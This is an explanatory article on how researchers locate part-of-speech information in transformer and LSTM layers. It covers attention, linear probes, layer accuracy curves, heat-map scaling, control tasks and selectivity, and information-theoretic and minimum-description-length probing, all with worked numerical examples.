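# Visualising which layers and dimensions of transformer models carry part-of-speech information

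## Part-of-speech tags and the parts of a transformer that can be drawn

A part of speech is a grammatical category of words, such as noun, verb or determiner. Transformer language models, which include BERT, the GPT series and almost all current chatbots, are neural networks that learn by predicting words in large amounts of text. The text is not labelled with parts of speech, but researchers can still recover these categories from the numbers a model computes while making a prediction. They draw charts and heat maps (grids in which colour represents a number) to show where in the model this information is located.

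*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntactic knowledge in transformers. Part of speech is one of the better-studied properties, but 69% of the papers test only English, and 58% of the results come from BERT and its variants.

### Tags, and how far the word alone settles them

A part-of-speech (POS) tag is a label for the category that a word has in its sentence. For example, "They can fish" usually means that they are able to fish, so "can" is an auxiliary and "fish" is a verb. But it could also mean that they put fish in cans, in which case "can" is the main verb and "fish" is a noun. "Can" and "fish" each allow two tags here, but only two of the four combinations give a grammatical sentence. Tagging means choosing the right label for each word, and in this sentence the choice for one word depends on the choice for its neighbour.

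Which labels are available depends on the tag set. The most widely shared set comes from a project that annotates many languages by a single scheme. Universal Dependencies' *Morphology*, its guidelines on words, allows exactly 17 tags, one per word, with no additions for particular languages. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate them with English words:

| Tag | Category | Examples |
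|---|---|---|
| ADJ | adjective | red, young |
| ADV | adverb | very, slowly |
| NOUN | common noun | cat, algorithm |
| VERB | main verb | draw, go |
| PROPN | proper noun | Regina, IBM |
| INTJ | interjection | oh, hello |
| ADP | preposition or postposition | in, under |
| AUX | auxiliary | can, should, are |
| CCONJ | coordinating conjunction | and, but |
| DET | determiner | a, the, this |
| NUM | numeral | two, 2026 |
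| PART | particle | not, infinitive "to" |
| PRON | pronoun | she, who |
| SCONJ | subordinating conjunction | whether, because |
| PUNCT | punctuation | comma, bracket |
| SYM | symbol | $, % |
| X | anything else | asdf |

The older Penn Treebank set, designed for English, makes finer distinctions. Six of its 36 core tags cover what the Universal set calls VERB, with separate tags for "eat" as a base form, "ate", "eating", "eaten", "eat" as a present-tense form and "eats". In Penn tags, "They can fish" is either PRP MD VB (pronoun, modal, base-form verb) or PRP VBP NN (pronoun, present-tense verb, noun). Annotated corpora often include both sets in separate columns, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which column the researchers used.

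Jurafsky and Martin report that only 14–15% of the distinct words in two standard English corpora have more than one possible tag, but these words make up 55–67% of running text. Most of them take one tag much more often than the others, so a method that gives every word its most frequent tag in the training data, ignoring the rest of the sentence, works surprisingly well. This baseline tags about 92% of words correctly on the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank. The best taggers reach about 97%, which is roughly human accuracy.

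The baseline fails only where a sentence needs context. If "can" is usually an auxiliary in the training data and "fish" is usually a noun, the baseline labels "They can fish" as pronoun, auxiliary, noun, which fits neither reading. Such failures lower overall accuracy by only about five points, so nearly all the benefit of context in English tagging has to appear between 92% and 97% accuracy.

Much of what people call part-of-speech information is information about which word it is, and this is partly by design. Under the Universal Dependencies guidelines, annotators tag a word mainly by its typical behaviour, as a dictionary would record it, rather than by an exceptional use. In "I am waiting for his 'yes'", for example, "yes" keeps the tag INTJ even though it sits where a noun would.

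### One token's way through the model

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, has about 118,000 entries. In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) found that mBERT's tokenizer splits 14.3% of English words but 75.7% of Korean ones. "They", "can" and "fish" are common enough that we can treat each as a single token.

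The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. BERT and GPT-2 also add a vector for the token's position. The result is the token's hidden vector, which each layer updates. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as making two additions to this vector, one from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately.

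Attention runs in several parallel units called attention heads. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each head multiplies the hidden vectors by learned matrices to get a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$ for every token. The attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

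where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over all tokens that token $i$ may draw on. This is the softmax function: it turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one.

In a small example with made-up numbers, all vectors have four coordinates, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and the query of "fish" is (1, 2, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
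|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | (2, −1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| can | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| fish | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. So "fish" gives two thirds of its attention to "can". The head mixes the value vectors in these proportions. If the value vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0) for "They", (0, 1, 0, 0) for "can" and (0, 0, 1, 0) for "fish", the mixture is (0.09, 0.67, 0.24, 0). A real head then passes the mixture through one more learned matrix, which this example omits. The layer adds the result to the hidden vector that "fish" already had. If that was (1, 0, 0, 1), it becomes (1.09, 0.67, 0.24, 1). This step is called the residual addition, and it keeps the old vector as part of the new one unless a later step cancels it.

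The feed-forward network then multiplies the updated vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and again adds the result to the hidden vector. The next layer repeats the whole process with its own matrices. Most models also rescale the vectors along the way, but that doesn't change this outline. After the last layer, a GPT-style model converts the latest token's hidden vector into a probability for every possible next token.

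The two main families of transformer differ in where their vectors get context from. In BERT, every token can attend to every position, which suits its training task of filling in words blanked out in the middle of a sentence. A GPT-style model predicts the next word, so each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The example above works the same way in both families because "fish" comes last. The difference matters for "can" in "They can swim" and "They can tuna". In a GPT-style model, the hidden vector of "can" is identical in the two sentences at every layer because the text up to that point is the same, so no method could read AUX from one vector and VERB from the other. In BERT, the two vectors can differ from the first layer on. Graichen and colleagues found that only 13% of the papers in their review compare the two families, so a claim about "transformers" usually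 rests on evidence from just one.

Papers also number layers differently. Ferrando and colleagues count the embedding as layer 0, which gives a 12-layer model 13 hidden vectors per token. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, number GPT-2's layers from 0 to 11, with layer 0 as the first processing step. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, count from one, starting at the layer closest to the input, and warn that the papers they survey may do otherwise. "Layer 4" can therefore be the fourth processing step in one paper and the fifth in another, which matters when comparing where two charts peak.

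### Probes, weights and dimensions

Much of what researchers draw comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden vector and predicts a property, here the POS tag. Researchers run the frozen model, store its hidden vectors, and train only the probe. The simplest probe is linear. For each tag, it computes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates plus a constant, then picks the tag with the highest total. For 17 tags and vectors of 768 numbers, the size in mBERT, this takes 13,073 parameters. Ács and colleagues used a slightly larger probe, with one hidden layer of 50 units and about 40,000 parameters. They kept it small so that it would have to use information in the hidden vectors instead of memorising the training words.

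A line chart can plot the share of words tagged correctly by a separate probe trained on each layer. It can also compare two versions of one model. In *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026), probe accuracy rose most in the later layers after further training, even in the comparison models that had not received the grammatical additions under study.

A different design trains one probe on a weighted mixture of all layers and learns the weight of each layer. The weights sum to one, and a bar chart of them shows which layers the probe weighted most heavily. They reflect how useful each layer was to that probe in combination with the others, which is not quite the same as how much part-of-speech information each layer contains.

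Attention weights can be drawn without a probe, because the model already computes them. For a single sentence, they can be shown as lines between words, with thicker lines for larger weights. For a whole corpus, one can compute the share of each head's attention that goes to nouns, for example, and use it to colour a grid with one cell for each head in each layer, or 144 cells for GPT-2 small.

Finally, one can rank the individual dimensions of a hidden vector by how much they help a probe tell tags apart. Papers differ in what they call a "neuron". Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word for the values inside the feed-forward network just after the non-linear function, while Vig and Belinkov use it for coordinates of query and key vectors. The distinction matters somewhat because in a purely linear network one can rotate the coordinates and undo the rotation in the next matrix without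 changing any output, so no single coordinate is special. The non-linear function breaks this symmetry, so Ferrando and colleagues expect the individual values right after it to be more meaningful. One cannot assume the same of ordinary hidden-vector dimensions when ranking them.

The height of an accuracy curve needs to be read against a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. For English POS tags it would be low, since ignoring context gives about 92% on the *Wall Street Journal* text. Even a good score may partly reflect memorised words. Control tasks, which replace the tags with random labels, are one way to check for this.

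Tokens cause another difficulty. Annotators tag words, while hidden vectors belong to tokens, and when a word has three tokens somebody must decide which vector the probe gets. Suppose a tokenizer cuts "fishmongers" into "fish", "mong" and "ers". Researchers may take the first piece, the last, the average of all three, or some learned combination; Ács and colleagues compared nine such methods. These are some of their mBERT results at layer 6, in per cent of words tagged correctly:

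| Language | Words split | First piece | Last piece | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| Czech | 53.0 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Korean | 75.7 | 84.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 |

The choice of which subword piece represents a word matters little in English. In Korean it makes a difference of nearly nine points, more than the gap between the English baseline and the best taggers. It can also change the shape of a layer-by-layer curve, because Ács and colleagues found that, across their tasks, the gap between first and last piece was larger in lower layers than in higher ones. Some of the rise in a first-piece curve may therefore be information from the word's ending reaching its beginning. In a GPT-style model the first piece has no access to later ones, so the last piece is the safer choice. Vig and Belinkov, who measured attention instead of training a probe, copied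 the word's tag to every piece. That avoids the choice but counts attention to a long noun once for each of its pieces.

### Encoded, used, faithfully explained

People use these pictures to support three different claims. The weakest is that the hidden vectors encode part-of-speech information, meaning that a probe can recover the tag from them. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information, meaning that removing or altering it changes the output. The third is that the picture faithfully explains a given output, meaning that it shows what produced that output, whether or not the explanation looks plausible to people.

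A model can encode the tag without using it. For example, a model's only task might be to report whether a sentence has more than five words, in a toy language where every word is clearly either a noun or a verb. Its hidden vectors have four coordinates. The third is +1 for verbs and −1 for nouns, which comes from the embedding and is carried along by the residual additions, and the fourth holds a count of the words. No layer uses the third coordinate, and the output step multiplies it by zero. A probe would separate nouns from verbs perfectly at every layer, so a chart of its accuracy by layer would be a flat line at 100%. But setting the third coordinate to zero throughout would not change the model's answers.

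Trained models can also encode properties that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran controlled tests on synthetic data and found that a probe could extract such a property with high accuracy. They conclude that probing should not be used to pinpoint what a model relies on. Belinkov makes the same point in his review. A probe is trained separately from the model it reads, so a good score shows that hidden vectors correlate with tags, but not whether the model uses the tags in its predictions. But he also cites a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's hidden states. The model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects, which suggests that it was using what this probe had found. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established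 that probing measures what information is available, not what the model causally uses.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, though for parse trees (which word depends on which) rather than POS tags. It trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models and tested whether models with better probe scores also behave more grammatically. It measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of paired English sentences in which a model should assign the acceptable sentence the higher probability. For example, "Many girls insulted themselves" should get a higher probability than "Many girls insulted herself". Over the whole benchmark, none of the three probes predicted the models' accuracy to a statistically significant degree. The best known, the structural probe, accounted for about 5% of the variation. Restricting the comparison to the link that determines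 which sentence is acceptable, such as that between subject and verb, helped little. Whether the probe found that link matched whether the model chose the right sentence in only 40–60% of cases. A higher probe score is therefore poor evidence of better grammar, but the study compared models without intervening on them, so it does not prove that any of them ignores its parse information.

Finding out whether a model uses part-of-speech information requires intervening on the model, as removal experiments do. Only 19% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed intervene on the model at all. Ravichander and colleagues point out that if a model still does its task with the information suppressed, it did not need the information, but a drop in performance does not prove that it did, since the drop can have other causes.

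Even if a model relies on POS information in general, a picture can misrepresent what happened in a particular sentence. In the worked example, the attention weight from "fish" to "can" was 0.67 and the weight from "fish" to "They" was only 0.09, and a heat map would show these weights as colours. But if the value vector of "can" had been (0, 0.1, 0, 0), "can" would have added only 0.067 to the hidden vector of "fish", less than the 0.09 from "They", and the heat map would look the same. Ferrando and colleagues give this neglect of vector size as a shortcoming of raw attention weights. Researchers have generally considered these weights unfaithful as explanations, though this is disputed.

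## Tagging accuracy measured at each layer

Researchers most often visualise part-of-speech information with a line chart of tagging accuracy against layer depth. For each point, they train a separate probe on that layer's vectors, keeping the probe design and training words the same, and test it on the same held-out text. Differences in accuracy should therefore reflect differences between layers, apart from some random variation in training the probes.

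### An early curve from translation models

Researchers drew such curves before BERT existed. Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, studied translation systems built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. They trained the systems on two million sentences of United Nations text, translating from English into Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian or Chinese. The part of each system that reads the English, called the encoder, had four layers. They froze it and trained a probe with one hidden layer of 500 units to predict Penn Treebank tags. Layer 0 is the word embeddings, and layer 1 is the first processing step. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five target languages:

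| Encoder | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads left to right only | 87.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Reads in both directions | 87.9 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

In the one-directional encoder, accuracy rises by 4.1 points between layers 0 and 1, where a word's vector first takes in information about other words. The three further layers never change it by more than 0.3 points, or about 160 of the 54,000 words in the test set. Accuracy is highest at layer 1 in the systems that translate into Arabic, Russian and Chinese, but at layer 4 in those that translate into Spanish and French. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that Spanish and French are closer to English, so English parts of speech may be more useful in the upper layers of those systems.

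The accuracies themselves are less impressive than how they change from layer to layer. Giving every word its most frequent tag scores 91.95% on the same test, and layers 1 to 4 of the one-directional encoder only match that baseline. These layers may still contain information from context, because the probe could be more accurate than the baseline on ambiguous words and less accurate on rare ones. A network of the same general kind, trained directly to tag, reached 95.55%.

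Belinkov and colleagues also trained a system to "translate" English into English. It reproduced its input almost perfectly, scoring 96.6 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct output. But its tagging accuracy rose only to 89.4% at layer 1 and then fell to 86.9% at layer 4, slightly below the accuracy from its embeddings. A network can evidently preserve a sentence well enough to copy it while making the tags harder for a probe to recover.

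### The same numbers as colours

A heat map shows these accuracies as shades. The plotting program assigns the lightest shade to some lower limit and the darkest to some upper limit, and places every other value in proportion:

$$\text{shade} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

The result depends heavily on the limits. For the one-directional encoder, with 0 as the lightest shade and 1 as the darkest, three choices give:

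| Layer | Accuracy | Limits 0 and 100 | Limits 87.9 and 92.0 | Limits 91.7 and 92.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 0.88 | 0.00 | not drawn |
| 1 | 92.0 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 91.7 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 91.8 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 91.9 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Plotting programs commonly stretch the colours to fit the lowest and highest values in the data. The last column shows the result of leaving out the embeddings and plotting only layers 1 to 4. Layer 1 is as dark as possible and layer 2 is blank, which makes it look as if part-of-speech information vanished and then slowly returned, even though accuracy varies by only 0.3 points across these layers.

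Limits of 0 and 100, by contrast, make the five cells look almost identical, although the step from layer 0 to layer 1 removes a third of the probe's errors. Another option is to set the lower limit at the accuracy of the most-frequent-tag baseline and the upper limit at that of the directly trained tagger. Layer 1 would then get a shade of 0.01 and every other layer would fall below the scale, which fairly shows how little this encoder gains over the baseline. Readers can't tell from the colours alone which limits were used, so a heat map needs a labelled colour bar or, better, the numbers in the cells.

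### ELMo, BERT and the first GPT

*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) has the fullest early set of layer-by-layer results for transformers. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of six models, including BERT, the first GPT (which they call the OpenAI transformer) and ELMo, a 2018 language model made of LSTMs that process text in both directions. A heat map summarises the results, with a row for each layer and a column for each task. The appendix gives the underlying numbers, and some of those for Penn Treebank tags are shown below. Layer 0 is the input embeddings in all three models.

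| Layer | ELMo (2 layers) | First GPT (12 layers) | BERT base (12 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.31 | 89.54 | 89.99 |
| 1 | 97.26 | 93.32 | 93.80 |
| 2 | 96.45 | 92.71 | 95.76 |
| 4 | – | 93.82 | 96.57 |
| 6 | – | 93.45 | 96.95 |
| 8 | – | 92.10 | 96.80 |
| 10 | – | 92.05 | 96.54 |
| 12 | – | 92.18 | 96.09 |

ELMo's tagging accuracy peaks at its first processing step, while BERT's rises until layer 6. More than four fifths of BERT's gain comes by layer 2, and accuracies from layer 4 to layer 11 lie within 0.55 points of each other. Layer 6 is only 0.03 points more accurate than layer 7, and the peak moved to layer 8 when Liu and colleagues used a corpus of web text instead of newspaper text. The curve is therefore better summarised as a steep rise, a long plateau and a slight decline than as evidence that BERT stores parts of speech in layer 6.

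Some of the early rise in accuracy may have little to do with grammar. ELMo builds its layer 0 from all the characters of a word and starts at 93.31%. BERT starts more than three points lower, close to the 90.49% that Liu and colleagues got from GloVe, a set of word vectors that don't change with context. When BERT's tokenizer split a word, Liu and colleagues gave the probe only the last piece, which at layer 0 contains no information about the rest of the word. A later layer can combine the pieces, which would raise accuracy even if the neighbouring words contributed nothing.

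The first GPT stays below 94% at every layer. Liu and colleagues attribute its weak results across tasks mainly to its reading only from left to right, and add that it was the only model trained on all lower-case text. The lack of capitals should matter for tagging, because a capital letter is a good clue to a proper noun. On web text, its accuracy also drops from 89.93% at layer 1 to 85.27% at layer 2, then recovers to 89.67% at layer 3. There is no similar dip at those layers on newspaper text. An accident in training one probe could have caused the drop, and only repeated runs could rule that out.

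The decline at the end is much larger in the 24-layer version of BERT, where accuracy falls from 96.73% at layers 13 and 14 to 92.60% at layer 24, barely above the most-frequent-tag baseline. Liu and colleagues think the last layers specialise in predicting words, the model's training task, at the expense of more general information. To test this, they trained a new word-prediction classifier on each layer of the ELMo models. In the LSTM versions, higher layers predicted words better and did worse on the probing tasks. The transformer version showed no such steady trend, although its top layer predicted words best. They did not run the test on BERT, so their explanation for its decline remains a plausible guess.

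### Larger models and training over time

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, drew curves for 25 models, ranging from BERT to models with about eight billion parameters, in six languages. They probed for a word's lexeme, meaning its dictionary entry ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural, rather than its POS tag. Both are relevant to tagging because Penn tags include a good deal of inflection and a probe might use the word's identity to guess its tag.

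In English, linear probes recovered inflection with 90–100% accuracy at nearly every depth. Lexeme accuracy started at 80–100% and fell in later layers, most steeply in BERT-type models. The drop was greatest in Turkish, from about 95% to 25%. Li and Subramani warn that part of the gap between inflection and lexeme accuracy may reflect task difficulty, because there are far more lexemes than inflection categories to choose from. They also start the accuracy axes of their English charts at 0.4 for readability, so 0.7 appears only half as high as 1.0.

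Heat maps for OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, two models with available copies saved during training, also show how the results change over training. Each map has training progress along the horizontal axis and layer depth up the vertical axis. The four maps for each model show inflection accuracy, lexeme accuracy, and the selectivity of each (accuracy minus accuracy on random labels). Inflection accuracy is already high in the earliest copies and changes little afterwards. Lexeme accuracy is highest early in training and tends to decline with both training and depth.

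Probe accuracy can stay nearly flat across layers even when the vectors change greatly. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, Li and Subramani found that a handful of directions accounted for almost all the variation between hidden vectors. Some coordinates also grew very large, reaching about 8,000 in one Qwen2.5 model, compared with 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. Inflection probes were still accurate in these layers.

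*Every Part Has Its Role*, the October 2026 study of further training mentioned earlier, gives newer measurements for POS itself. The study further trained Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model from 2024, on extra sentences in which a related word replaces a noun, verb or adjective. It then used linear probes to tell these three categories apart at nine depths, from the embeddings at layer 0 to layer 32. For comparison, it trained matched models on the original sentences, repeated to make up the same amount of text. The table gives the average change in probe accuracy, in percentage points, from the model before any of this training.

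| Layer | Ordinary models | Models with dictionary replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 4 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| 8 | +0.25 | +0.27 |
| 12 | +1.23 | +1.23 |
| 16 | +0.33 | +0.32 |
| 20 | +0.76 | +0.76 |
| 24 | +1.01 | +1.03 |
| 28 | +1.27 | +1.44 |
| 32 | +1.52 | +1.76 |

At the last layer, the models with replacements gained 1.76 points and the ordinary models (middle column) gained 1.52, which leaves 0.24 for the replacements. The replacements gave no advantage at layers 12 to 20. The probe gains also did not track performance on other tasks. Replacing verbs helped most consistently on the study's seven classification tasks, but replacing all three categories gave the clearest extra gain in probe accuracy.

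### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

All these curves assume that a high score reflects the hidden vectors. But a probe trained on nearly a million tagged words might do much of the work itself, by recognising each word from its vector and memorising the tag that usually goes with it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how easily a probe can do this:

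1. For every distinct word in the corpus, draw one of the 45 Penn tags at random. Common tags have a higher chance, so the random labels are about as unevenly distributed as the real ones.
2. Relabel the corpus, giving every occurrence of a word the label drawn for it, whatever the context.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same hidden vectors to predict these labels.
4. Test it on held-out text and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the real POS probe. The difference is the selectivity.

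Suppose "they" is randomly assigned the label for past-tense verbs, "can" the label for determiners and "fish" the label for prepositions. The correct answer for "They can fish" is always past-tense verb, determiner, preposition, whichever meaning the sentence has. Knowledge of grammar does not help, because the labels of "can" and "could", or "fish" and "fishes", are unrelated. The probe has to identify each word and reproduce the label that word had in training. It can only guess at words that did not occur in training, so its best score is the share of test words that did, plus some correct guesses.

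Hewitt and Liang tried this on the first LSTM layer of ELMo with several probes:

| Probe | POS tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

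ELMo's vectors have 1,024 coordinates, so the linear probe has about 46,000 parameters and the probe with one large hidden layer has more than a million. The extra parameters improve POS accuracy by 0.1 points and accuracy on random labels by 21.6 points. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 prevents much of the memorising and lowers POS accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual remedy, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It did not help here, as selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

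Low selectivity shows only that the probe could have memorised the tags. However, Hewitt and Liang found that in names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the large probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the corpus tags it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They hypothesise that the large probe combines two separate clues, a plural ending and membership in a name, into a category that the vectors do not mark.

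### Layers that trade places

Ranking two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two LSTM layers, again with linear probes. They also included an LSTM with random weights that took ELMo's trained word embeddings as input.

| Hidden vectors | POS tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on trained embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
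| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second LSTM layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer is 0.6 points ahead on accuracy, but the second is 5.4 points ahead on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang point out that the first layer is closer to the embeddings, so a probe can more easily identify the word there and use it to guess the tag. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from this rather than from a better representation of part of speech. The second layer is only slightly more accurate than the untrained LSTM, but its selectivity is more than ten points higher.

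The second layer has lower POS accuracy than the first, and its higher selectivity comes entirely from a six-point fall in accuracy on the random labels. This doesn't show that it contains more part-of-speech information. Selectivity would also rise in a layer that retained less information about word identity and gained no grammatical information, as long as its POS accuracy fell less than its accuracy on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang leave open which of the two layers represents parts of speech better.

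*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) plots selectivity at each layer for seven multilingual BERT-type models and six languages: Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. In most of the charts, selectivity is low in the early layers, rises through the middle, levels off deeper in the model and dips slightly at the end. Igbo is the exception, as its selectivity is zero or negative at some layers. Aduah and Meyer link this to how little text from Igbo's language family was in the models' training data.

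Two features of the set-up could exaggerate the rise in these curves. First, selectivity goes up whenever words become harder to identify, and Li and Subramani found that word identity fades with depth. Second, Aduah and Meyer gave the probe the first piece of each split word, which Ács and colleagues showed lowers accuracy most in the lower layers. Neither effect rules out a real gain in the middle layers, but measuring that gain would require the accuracies on both tasks and a run with the last piece of each split word.

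The location also varies between models that process the same language. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, tested RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, and its multilingual counterpart XLM-R. They tried layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 and chose the one with high probe accuracy and a large drop after they subtracted a category's average vector. For English POS tags this was layer 3 in RoBERTa and layer 9 in XLM-R. In XLM-R it was also layer 9 for Italian, but layer 12 for Greek. To check their probe, they measured its accuracy on the real tags (96%) and on random labels (63%), a selectivity of 33 points. They trained for the same number of steps on both, and the probe might have memorised more of the random labels with longer training.

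### What random labels measure

Hewitt and Liang's method assumes that only the probe can learn the random labels, since no model has encountered them before. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found evidence against this in *Probing via Prompting*. To avoid using a separate classifier, they appended the word to be tagged to the end of the sentence and had a frozen GPT-2 small predict the tag as the next token. They trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, which steered the model towards the task. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights.

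| Method | GPT-2, POS tags | GPT-2, random labels | Untrained copy, POS tags | Untrained copy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the worst method by selectivity on the trained model, with 19.80 points against 24.43 and 40.81 for the probes. On the untrained copy it looks like the best, because it scores 13.14% on the real tags, hardly more than the 12.58% from always answering with the most common tag. The prefix therefore seems to learn very little about tagging by itself.

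Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the random labels. Accuracy on these labels, the control score, depends on the hidden vectors as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. With an untrained GPT-2 in place of the trained one, it fell from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting and by 13 to 24 points for the probes. Memorising a label for each word requires vectors that distinguish the words, and training evidently makes them easier to tell apart.

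The objection weakens Hewitt and Liang's comparison of small and large probes less than it weakens comparisons between layers, because both probes use the same vectors. Between layers, the vectors change, and the control score changes with them. In the table, the linear probe uses only the last layer, while the other probe uses a learned mixture of layers 1 to 12. Some of the gap between their results may therefore come from the difference in layers.

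### Whether a layer can add information

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise a more basic objection. A model computes its hidden vectors from the sentence and nothing else, so the vectors cannot hold more information about the tags than the sentence does. Let $T$ be the tags, $S$ the sentence and $H_\ell$ all the hidden vectors at layer $\ell$. The mutual information $I(T;X)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces one's uncertainty about $T$. Each layer is a function of the one before, and applying a function can lose information but never create it. Hence

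$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;H_0) \ge I(T;H_1) \ge I(T;H_2) \ge \dots$$

On a chart, this quantity could only stay level or fall across the layers, but the curves for probes rise. This is compatible with the inequality for two reasons. First, a probe reads the vector of one token, while $H_\ell$ covers the whole sentence. The embedding of "fish" contains no information about whether "can" comes before it, but the vector of "fish" after the first layer may, because attention has moved that information between tokens without adding to the total. Second, a probe's design limits what information it can extract. A linear probe may fail at one layer and succeed at the next because the model has rearranged the same information into a form that weighted sums can extract.

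Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers measuring how much information a representation contains should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate. Hewitt and Liang advise the opposite, preferring small and selective probes. If one accepts Pimentel and colleagues' argument, however, an ideal probe with access to the whole sentence would score the same at every layer that preserves the sentence, so the chart couldn't be used to compare those layers. In the English-to-English system, for example, the information needed for tagging must still have been there, because the system could reconstruct its input almost perfectly, but the ordinary probe did worse at layer 4 than on the embeddings. People mostly want a layer chart to show how easy the tags are to extract, which is different from how much information is present.

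### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this ease. They imagine that Alice has the hidden vectors and the tags, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of $p$, sending that tag takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get him one.

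In the simpler of their two versions, Alice and Bob agree on the design of the probe and the random seed. Alice sends a small first block of tags without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible tags. Both train the probe on this block and use it to encode the next. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the tags. If there are $m$ blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$ and the first holds $n_1$ tags, the total is

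$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{m} \; \sum_{w \in B_b} -\log_2 q_{b-1}(\text{tag of } w \mid \text{vector of } w)$$

where $w$ runs over the words in a block and $q_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$.

Suppose there are eight words and two possible tags. The first two tags take one bit each to encode. If a probe trained on those two words gives the correct tag a probability of 0.8 for each of the next two, those tags take 0.32 bits each. If a second probe, trained on the first four words, gives the correct tag a probability of 0.95 for each of the last four, those tags take 0.07 bits each, and the total is 2.9 bits. At another layer, the first probe might reach only 0.6, which takes 0.74 bits per tag, while the second still reaches 0.95. The total is then 3.8 bits. The tags were harder to learn from this layer's vectors, although the final probes are equally good.

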